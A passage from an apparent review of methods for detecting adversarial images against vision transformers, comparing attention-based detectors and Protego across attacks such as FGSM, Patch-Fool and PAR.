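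The detectors also depend partly on known attacks, because the researchers chose which layer of the ViT to inspect by testing each one on images from FGSM, a single-step gradient attack. Detection performance also varies by model. On CaiT, another transformer, the attention detector's AUC for Patch-Fool fell to 0.687, while the class-token detector reached 0.901.

*Protego* (2025) likewise uses the difference in attention between normal and adversarial images, but trains a detector to recognise it. The detector's AUC exceeded 0.95 for each of six common attacks.

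Sun and colleagues mention PAR in their survey of earlier work, but none of the nine attacks they test searches by querying the target. Patch-Fool produces the images most like PAR's finished ones, since both attacks concentrate strong noise in a few places. But Patch-Fool optimises its noise to attract attention, while PAR leaves random noise that may barely alter the attention map. The attention detector, which scores highly on Patch-Fool, may therefore do less well on PAR.
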